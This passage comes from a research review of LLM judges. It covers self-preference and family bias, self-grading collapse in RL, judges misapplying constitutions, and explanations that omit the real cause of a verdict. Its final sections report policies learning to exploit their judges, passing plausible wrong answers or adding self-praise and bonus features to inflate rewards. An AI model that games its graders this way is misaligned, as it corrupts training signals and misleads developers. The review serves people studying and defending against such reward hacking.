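where $y_{ij}$ is how often judge $j$ chose author $i$'s text over the human one. The term $a_i$ captures how attractive the author's text was to every judge, $b_j$ captures how much the judge liked model-written text in general, and $\gamma$ is the extra preference when judge and author are the same model.

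The estimated premium that judges gave their own answers, $\gamma$, was 1.9 percentage points across the three datasets. To see whether chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each answering model's "self" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so the result is good evidence against a large effect in these five models, but the test could easily miss a premium of 2 or 3 points.

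### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the judges did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Compared their own answers with a rival's | Self-preference, mostly in small judges |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Compared inferior answers, their own or another model's, with a better one | About a tenth of the earlier effect remained, mostly in large judges |
| Yang and colleagues | Compared their own answers with others of similar quality | 8 favoured themselves, 9 favoured others |
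| Ansari and colleagues | Ranked eight medical answers | All 8 favoured themselves |
| Żatuchin | Chose between human and model descriptions | No detectable premium |

The method of calculation does not explain why the last two results appear to conflict the most. In a complete table of judges and authors, $\gamma$ is the average of the cells where a model judges itself minus the average of the other cells. Ansari and colleagues compute the same difference using ranks.

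The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. A product description mostly restates facts that every author received, whereas a medical answer depends on what its author believes about the treatment, and a judge with the same belief will tend to agree. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models read passages they had written themselves. The models' own passages had a 14.8-point advantage, but those passages also repeated what the models already believed.

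Ranking eight answers can also make a slight preference look large. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so a small advantage could move an answer past several others. In Żatuchin's data, by contrast, the only alternative was a human text. The models in that data also date from 2024 or earlier, while the medical study used models from 2026.

Studies can also overstate their certainty by using the number of judgements, rather than the number of models, as the sample size. An analysis of Żatuchin's data by individual choice gave a self-preference effect 3.9 standard errors above zero. But results varied between pairs of judge and author much more than the number of choices could explain, and the effect was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for this. Similarly, Ansari and colleagues' narrow interval of 1.18 to 1.26 places applies only to their eight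 judges, and a different set of models could give quite a different average.

### Favouring relatives

Much of the self-preference in the medical study seems to be family preference. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes judges ranking their own answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of family. Combining it with the 1.22-place result does allow a rough separation, however. Let $o$ be how much higher the author ranks an answer than judges from other families do, and $s$ the same for the other model in the author's family. Then

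$$\frac{o+s}{2}=1.27,\qquad o-\frac{s}{7}=1.22$$

The solution is about 1.39 places for the model that wrote the answer and 1.16 for the judge from the same company, which was therefore almost as favourable.

Żatuchin did not find that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other's answers, but one pair of related models is too few to test for this bias. Two other studies that Żatuchin cites excluded judges' scores for their own answers and found that judges favoured related models. Awuni and colleagues (2026) measured a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 points across four families of open-weight models, and Philipp and colleagues (2026) measured 6.6 points for the GPT family and 11.5 for the Gemma family.

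A judge may also favour a model trained on text the judge wrote, because the two write alike. Li, Sun and colleagues call this bias "preference leakage" in a paper first released in 2025. According to Żatuchin, they found that judges favoured both models trained on their output and models from the same family.

A reference judge used to check the results of training may share the preferences of the judge that supplied the reward if both belong to the same model family. Agreement between the two is then weaker evidence that the policy has improved.

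### When every answer comes from one policy

Self-preference should arguably matter little in training. It is a bias towards answers from a particular model, and the same model writes every answer in a GRPO group, so they all get the same bonus, which cancels when their scores are compared.

The argument fails when the compared answers come from several models. Developers who collect preference labels in advance may use answers from many models, and a judge that favours its own family will label too many of that family's answers as winners. A preference model trained on those labels can learn to reward the family's writing style, whichever model is the policy.

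Even when one model wrote all the answers, a judge may give a larger bonus to those that resemble what it would have written itself. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Ansari and colleagues, found that judges rated low-perplexity text, which they find more predictable, higher than people did. Żatuchin adds that this held regardless of who wrote the text. Eight answers from one policy can differ in predictability, so the bonus wouldn't cancel out among them. Over many updates, the policy could drift towards the judge's style.

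Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that style accounts for some but not all of self-preference. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. They also fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. Those models' self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the companies' own chat versions, which were trained on different data. The experiments measured judges' verdicts, so they don't show how far a policy trained by such a judge would move towards the judge's style.

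### Models that grade themselves

The argument from cancellation also doesn't account for shared mistakes. If the policy and the judge are the same model, a misconception that leads the policy to a wrong answer may also lead the judge to accept that answer. Correct answers in the group then get no advantage over the wrong one, or the judge rejects them.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using its own verdicts as the reward. Its average accuracy on six tests fell from 25.7% to 13.4%, while training with an answer key raised it to 38.9%. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 54.8% to 22.5%. (Rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer, another way to train without labels, did much better.)

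A model specialised in mathematics may be an unusually poor judge, so the size of the fall may differ for stronger models. The study also did not compare it with a different judge of equal accuracy, so the result shows that self-grading can be very harmful, but not how much of the harm came from using the same model in both roles.

In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues compared the effects of rewarding wrong answers and withholding reward from correct ones. They trained a smaller Qwen model on arithmetic, using an answer key to assign rewards and deliberately adding errors to those rewards. With the total amount of error held constant, the model's final accuracy was lower when a larger share of the errors rewarded wrong answers.

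Their explanation is that withholding reward weakens the push towards correct answers, whereas rewarding a wrong answer gives it a positive advantage. The difference is clearest on hard prompts, such as one where only one answer in eight is correct. If the judge rejects that answer, all eight rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the judge accepts it and one wrong answer, both get an advantage of 1.73, so the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct one. Egashira and colleagues also found, in runs with faulty checkers, that wrong rejections did much less harm than wrong acceptances.

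The smaller experiment also tested rewards based on the policy's own predictions. These rewards strengthened learning when the policy's most common answer was correct and amplified errors when it was wrong. In self-graded training, errors accumulated and increasingly involved accepting wrong answers. Using the model as a judge weakened the overall link between rewards and its own most common answer, but the link could remain strong when that answer was wrong, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

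### What reduces self-preference

Ansari and colleagues found that hiding who wrote each answer barely changed how much judges favoured their own. Average self-preference was 1.15 places when the names were shown and 1.24 on the same questions when they were hidden. However, Żatuchin cites Chae and colleagues (2026), who found that labelling an answer as the judge's own was enough to change its score.

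Rubrics have reduced self-preference in some studies but not others. Ansari and colleagues measured a self-preference of 1.22 places with their five criteria and 1.26 without them. They also cite Pombal and colleagues (2026), who found that self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no criteria meant to be fully objective. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. The reduction was 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% in the other three. Asking judges to reason in writing first did not reliably reduce self-preference in that study or in Roytburg and colleagues' tests.

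Barzdukas and colleagues tried changing the judge's internal computation. They derived a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, and added it to the model's activations at one layer while it judged. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5, and three outside models decided which of its votes were justified. The table shows how many votes each method reversed when the judge wasn't told which model had written each summary. The fine-tuned judge was trained on examples of all three kinds of vote. A perfect method would reverse every vote in the first column and none in the others.

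| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, vector from averaged differences | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, vector from optimisation | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The first steering vector mostly made the judge vote against its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. The second reversed about half of the justified votes for either model. Fine-tuning corrected fewer unjustified votes but also reversed far fewer justified ones. A prompt that warned the judge about self-preference corrected no unjustified votes.

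Using a judge from another model family avoids self-grading, but it doesn't remove preferences that models share. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, all five model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people did so 36% of the time. A panel of those five models would have agreed on a preference that most people didn't have.

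## Tests of whether judges apply the criteria they are given

Some developers write a constitution, a list of principles or rules for the behaviour they want, and have a judge apply it to the policy's answers. The policy learns from the judge's verdicts, so the constitution matters only as far as the judge applies it. The verdict may not follow from the written criterion, the judge's stated reason may not be what decided the verdict, and the judge may apply a different standard late in training than at the start.

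### Reversing a criterion

If a criterion is reversed and the answer stays the same, the judge's verdict should change. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. They used Mistral-7B, a small language model, to reverse each criterion, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge the same answer against both versions. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of answers from a Llama model.

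In most of the other pairs, the judge decided that the answer failed both versions, which happened with 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's. Some of these double failures may be correct. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and its reversal, "states an incorrect dose". The researchers checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed, but this check would not rule out such cases.

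A companion test kept the criterion the same and changed the answer. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge accepted 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, which gives a $J$ of about 0.20, compared with 0 for random guessing. Mistral-7B may have written some answers badly, so the judge could be somewhat better than this.

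Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its accuracy, averaged over the two possible verdicts, was between 80% and 88%. This result is weaker evidence of a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

All these figures come from one judge with 7 billion parameters. Evidence from other tasks suggests that larger judges do better. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models check security reports against six hand-written yes-or-no questions. The models passed 96% to 100% of the correct reports, and Sonnet 5.5, the main judge, also caught every flawed report. The task was easier than HealthBench, though, because the researchers planted the flaws and wrote the questions to find them.

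Training a model to follow written policies may partly make up for its small size. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), six models applied long definitions of harmful content. The small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 far more often than the larger models did. In 93% of those disagreements, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus did not, typically because it reacted to a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions that followed in the definition. But a 20-billion-parameter model trained to follow written policies performed about as well as the frontier models on most of the labels.

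A developer can run the reversal test before training starts. If the verdicts barely change with the criterion, rewriting the constitution will have little effect on what the policy learns.

### The same rule alone and among 57

A judge may apply a rule correctly when given only that rule, but differently when the rule is part of a long list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Six judges each examined 500 conversations, once with the whole list and once with each rule in a separate call.

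In one conversation, a parent asked whether it was safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The assistant replied that melatonin was generally considered safe for short-term use and added that it would "probably try it for a few weeks". Liao and colleagues first gave the judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, only the rule against giving regulated advice. The judge found a violation, reasoning that the reply went beyond general information into medical advice. When the prompt contained all 57 rules, the judge noted a possible missing disclaimer but found no violation of any rule, including the one on regulated advice.

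In another case, a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking over from a drunker driver, and the assistant told them to do so immediately. GPT-OSS-120B found that this advice encouraged illegal behaviour when it was given only the rule about illegal behaviour, but described the same advice as encouraging safe behaviour when it was given the full list of rules.

The researchers call a judge inconsistent on a conversation when

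$$Y_{\text{all}}\neq\max_i Y_i$$

where $Y_{\text{all}}$ is its verdict on the whole list, $Y_i$ is its separate verdict on rule $i$, and a verdict is 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for no violation. In other words, one broken rule should mean a broken list. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

Some of that rise comes simply from making more calls. If each separate call had a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation, 57 calls would produce at least one in 68% of conversations. But the researchers also compared verdicts rule by rule, which avoids this problem. Between 65% and 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, received significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the full list. The judges' overall verdicts nearly always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts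 they gave in the same call, so mistakes in combining verdicts were not the cause.

The more lenient verdict may be right. Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be creative", and a judge that sees only that rule may fault a plain factual answer that needs no creativity. Lawyers also read a provision in light of those around it. The study has no correct verdicts to compare with the judges' verdicts in such cases. The judges were also more lenient on several of the rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including those on staying within an agreed scope of autonomy and preventing imminent harm, and leniency is harder to defend there.

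Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two.
- **Training the judge.** They trained Gemma-4-31B with GRPO, rewarding overall verdicts that matched the strictest of the untrained model's separate verdicts. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.
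- **Rewriting the rules.** One copy of Gemma rewrote the list to make it less ambiguous while another searched for conversations that were still ambiguous. The two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent and about 4% inconsistent. Both added rules that ranked the other rules or made exceptions to them.

The trained judge became more consistent by becoming stricter on the full list. The researchers note that they could equally have trained it to make its separate verdicts match the overall one, so developers have to decide which reading they intend.

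Lengthening a checklist does not always change how a judge answers the questions on it. When Asgari and colleagues put the same question in a shorter or a longer checklist, only 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, hardly more than when they repeated the same checklist. Their checklists had at most 12 questions, each about whether a report contained something specific. The surrounding rules have more room to affect how a judge interprets a broad rule such as "Be warm".

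In training, the format of the judgement determines whether the policy learns from a judge's reading of a rule alone or alongside others. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues drew one principle for each comparison, so their judge saw each rule alone. In the version of *Rubrics as Rewards* that worked best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score. If such a judge overlooks violations of one rule, answers that break it get the same reward as answers that follow it, so the reward does not train the policy to follow that rule. No one has yet measured this effect with the 57 rules, because Liao and colleagues did not train a policy.

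### Reasons that leave out the cause

Developers often ask a judge to explain its verdict, partly to check whether it used the right criteria. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether such explanations mention an irrelevant influence on the verdict. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added invented labels, such as a date of 2025 for the first answer and 1950 for the second. Then they swapped the labels and asked the judge again, with the texts in the same order and the temperature at zero.

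The verdict shift rate is meant to measure the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason. In comparisons of factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950, which the researchers report as a shift of 30%. Verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so at least 30% of the verdicts changed.

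GPT-4o also favoured answers attributed to experts. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as written by an expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. None of the explanations from the study's two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, mentioned a label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. The table shows the effect of the date labels on five of them.

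| Judge | Shift, factual answers (points) | Explanations mentioning the date | Shift, stories (points) | Explanations mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth, Claude-3-Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. Labels about the author's education also had strong effects that explanations seldom mentioned, and labels about the source appeared in at most 2% of explanations.

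A judge with an acknowledgment rate below 100% may still be explaining its verdicts accurately. If a label changes 30% of verdicts, the explanations for the other 70% need not mention it. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date often enough to account for their shifts, and preferring a recent answer there can be sensible, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. Neither point holds for the stories, where a date is little evidence of quality and the same two models almost never mentioned it. But the judges gave only brief reasons, so longer explanations might have revealed more.

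A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. When the verdict stayed the same, they measured how far the explanation's wording shifted towards the label. Judges substantially adapted both their verdicts and their explanations to the labels. Both were markedly more stable when the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then scored only from those notes.

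A developer who reads a judge's explanations to check that it is following the constitution could therefore miss the real cause of a verdict. Changing one suspected influence and asking the judge again is a better test. The policy can't write such labels, but it could learn to claim in an answer that it reflects the latest guidelines or an expert's view. These experiments did not test whether such claims have the same effect as the labels.

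### Criteria that change during grading

People often work out what they want only after seeing some answers. Asgari and colleagues trace the term "criteria drift" to EvalGen, a 2024 study in which people's criteria shifted as they graded a model's outputs. A constitution written before anyone has examined the policy's answers will probably need revision for the same reason. Developers can ask a language model to revise it, and Asgari and colleagues tested this approach.

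The test used reports on the security of 12 invented cloud-computing systems. Each report was known to be correct or flawed, and it passed only if the judge answered yes to every question on a checklist. With six hand-written questions, about 96% of the correct reports passed. With twelve questions written by Claude Opus 5.5, only about 4% passed, mostly because the questions required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems. Changing the judge moved either figure by only a few percentage points, but all the judges were Claude models.

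Small errors also add up when a report must get a "yes" on every question to pass. If each of ten questions wrongly rejects 5% of correct reports and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports will pass. For another model-written checklist, allowing one "no" answer raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

The researchers then asked Claude models to review the hand-written checklist for ambiguities and gaps over four rounds. When Opus revised it, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. When Sonnet revised it, the share fell to 64%. The revisers had again added requirements such as advice on repairs. Testing the checklist on examples written by the same model did not reveal the problem. In an earlier attempt to repair a model-written checklist, the judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71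 of 72 such examples but still failed 94% of the real correct reports.

A few human labels helped much more, but a later revision without labels undid most of the gain. On RAGTruth, a public set of answers that people have checked for invented claims, a model-written checklist passed 43% of faithful answers. This rose to 71% after Opus revised the checklist using 48 labelled examples, then fell to 46% after another revision without labels.

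To see which questions the revisers removed, Asgari and colleagues divided responsibility for each rejected report equally among the questions that rejected it. Two questions that reject a flawed report each get half the credit, and a question that alone rejects a correct report gets all the blame. Of the 186 questions that the revisers deleted, 78 had each been the only one to catch some flawed report, and only two had helped reject a correct one. Some deletions left whole kinds of omission undetected. The best safeguard protected questions that came from people or from labels, and rejected other changes that made the checklist wrongly fail correct reports or miss a flawed report that no other question caught. It kept nine of ten revised checklists within five points of their original quality.

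An unnecessary requirement, such as advice on repairs, affects training once some of the answers in a group meet it. Those answers earn a higher reward, and the policy learns to include the advice. Revising a constitution with a model may therefore give the policy habits that the developer never asked for, even if the revision doesn't change any principle outright. Asgari and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues in which edits that kept the criteria and passed standard checks still shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%.

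### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

A judge's standard can also change while the rubric stays the same. A provider may update the model behind the judge, and in Sunkavalli's essay-scoring study, severity changed between versions. If average scores then fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which, designed for companies that use a judge to monitor a product.

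1. Before monitoring starts, set aside 200 answers that people have scored, called anchors. The judge scores them too, and the average difference between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
2. During monitoring, pick a random anchor after every fifth ordinary answer and have the current judge score it again.
3. Track whether the difference from the human scores has moved away from the baseline. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift must come from the judge.
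4. Run a separate alarm on the product's ordinary scores, which goes off when they fall.
5. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within 300 answers after the product alarm, attribute the change to the judge. If only the product alarm goes off, attribute it to the product.

The alarms have to work under constant checking. A common method applies a statistical test with a 5% error rate after every new observation, and in Li's simulations it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's alarms instead work like a series of bets. Each starts with a stake of 1, and every anchor multiplies it by

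$$1+\lambda\,(g_0-g)$$

where $g_0$ is the baseline difference, $g$ is the new one (both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results. This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and a second one with the sign reversed bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

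Suppose a new judge scores every anchor 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a difference of 0.05 after rescaling. With $\lambda=1$, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.05, so the stake reaches 100 after 95 anchors, or about 475 ordinary answers. Real scores are noisy, so the number of anchors needed varies.

Li tested the method on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, and never attributed it to the product. That last result was partly guaranteed, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the product alarm reacts only to falls. In a harder test, with a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly identified a judge change in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in all 120 with summaries. The product had also become worse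 in half of these runs, but "judge" still counted as the correct answer, so a team would have to look for a product problem after dealing with the judge.

The method depends on checking anchors often enough. With 50 anchors, checked after every twentieth answer, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes to the product when they affected only the judge.

A developer could use the same anchors during training. The policy is supposed to change then, so its average score can't be used to tell whether the judge has changed too. A uniform change in the judge's severity would normally cancel out under GRPO, but new versions of a judge also rank answers differently. The two Gemini models' verbosity scores correlated at only 0.46, although some of that disagreement may be ordinary noise.

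Fixed anchors cannot detect errors that appear only on new kinds of answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, neither alarm would have gone off, because the judge was unchanged and the scores were rising.

### How much detail to write down

More detailed definitions can make judges agree much more often. Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, wrote a separate constitution for each of three kinds of harmful content. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines and includes required elements, decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. When models disagreed about a conversation, an AI system found the ambiguous passage in the constitution and proposed a correction for a person to approve.

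GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a sample of real ChatGPT conversations showed harassing intent. They disagreed on 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition and on 0.4 when they used the full constitution, a 57-fold reduction that was the largest in the study. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

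These figures probably overstate the improvement in judgement. The constitutions exclude many cases that the short definitions covered, such as insults aimed at fictional characters, and left as few as 16 positive examples of harassment in the sample. With so few positives, much of the agreement could be due to chance, which the study did not correct for. A comparison on a set of deliberately harmful requests is more convincing, because people and models used the same constitution. For non-violent crime, three human annotators were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models.

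This finding is compatible with Liao and colleagues' finding that judges were more lenient when given longer lists of rules. Berlin and Swanda's judges applied one category at a time, and the extra text settled doubtful cases within it, whereas Liao and colleagues added more rules on different subjects. A long definition can still create conflicts. When the leading models disagreed under the full constitutions, they often cited different passages of the same document.

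Broad principles can also work, at least with large models. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained preference models to give lower scores to statements that express, for example, a wish for power or survival. They compared two sets of labels for the same prompts and answers, one based on principles written for five specific traits and the other on general principles about the good of humanity, such as "Which of these responses indicates a preference for avoiding any harm to humanity?"

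The general principles did nearly as well on some traits. They did worst on statements in which a model insists on an identity of its own, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. This may be because such statements have a less obvious connection with human welfare. The general principles also worked well only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters, and the next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse. The judge that supplied the labels always had 175 billion parameters, so this result shows only that the size of the model trained on the labels matters, not how large a judge has to be. Kundu and colleagues chose the wording of the general principles somewhat arbitrarily, and better wording might have narrowed the gap.

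A more detailed constitution may improve some qualities of a model's responses more than others. In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*, Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024) had a model play a doctor, receive feedback based on one of four constitutions, and repeat the consultation. The 215 human raters preferred the results of the most detailed constitution for building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. It gave no clear advantage in collecting or explaining information, and did worse than no constitution at helping patients to manage their treatment. The study did not train the model, and it used only two patient cases, with one final conversation per case and constitution, so the differences may partly reflect those particular conversations.

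Specific rules are most useful when developers already know the intended answer to a doubtful case, while a general principle can cover cases that no one foresaw. But a general principle also leaves more decisions to the judge. Kundu and colleagues regard this as a significant drawback, because a model with opaque reasoning then decides questions of value that people could have answered in the constitution.

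## Training runs in which the model learns to exploit its judge

Training a policy on a judge's rewards is the most direct way to find out which of the judge's faults the policy will exploit. Most researchers train on one judge's rewards and have a reference judge grade the policy's answers at regular intervals. The policy is probably improving as long as both scores rise. If the training judge's score keeps rising after the reference judge's has levelled off or started to fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

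### Where the two scores part

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded the Qwen model's answers to questions from HealthBench-Hard. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. Claude's scores then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score had fallen 22 points from its peak by step 600.

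A gap between two judges' scores proves little by itself, since one judge may be more lenient, but a constant difference in leniency can't make one score fall while the other rises. The reference judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, so the researchers also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

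An answer key gives firmer evidence of whether a model is exploiting its judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on new problems over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
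|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The judges don't fully explain these results, because even rewards from the answer key gave the smaller policy no detectable gain. Answer-key rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points.

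The wrong answers that judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A policy can therefore exploit a judge without writing anything strange, if training favours mistakes that are easy to overlook.

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were fooled less in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations). Judge size alone predicted this less well. When the smaller policy was trained, Qwen2.5-7B eventually accepted the equivalent of 37% of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85% for OLMo-2-7B.

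### Adding a known bias to the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, and the reward is

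$$r=s+0.5\,b$$

where $s$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The policy is trained on the sum, but the researchers record both parts.

The researchers tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise, and a particular output format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and another on HealthBench. They counted exploitation as having begun once both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

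| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Blessings | VerInstruct | Not given | Not observed |
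| Format | HealthBench | Not given | Not observed |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For example, if 20% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 12% of successful ones did. A feature that often accompanies good answers spreads as the policy learns the task, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage is based on the same idea.

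Within each task, the model always exploited features with higher odds ratios earlier. With only three exploited features per task, this order would occur by chance one time in 36. The ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is overall. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare in those tasks, in which case the model might have found them with longer training. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 affected when the model exploited the features but not the order.

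Once exploitation had begun, the use of most features rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard to produce. When instructed to use it, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise, the bias that the model took longest to exploit, did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training with no added bias raised this to 47.4. The score reached 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, but fell to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. The self-praise bonus also caused the largest loss on a test of instruction following. Self-praise had accompanied worse answers from the start, so rewarding it may have made those answers more common. A short trial run that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence that a judge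 is safe to train with.

These biases were probably easier to exploit than natural ones. A bonus of 0.5 is large when a rubric score above 0.5 counts as success, and the second judge checked only for the feature. The judge "without bias" was also an ordinary language model, with whatever biases it already had.

### Which flaw the policy finds first

A real judge may have many flaws, and a developer would like to know before training which one matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a measure called exposure:

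$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is how often the policy produces a pattern before training, and FPR is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time yields about six rewards per step. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of answers yields fewer than one.

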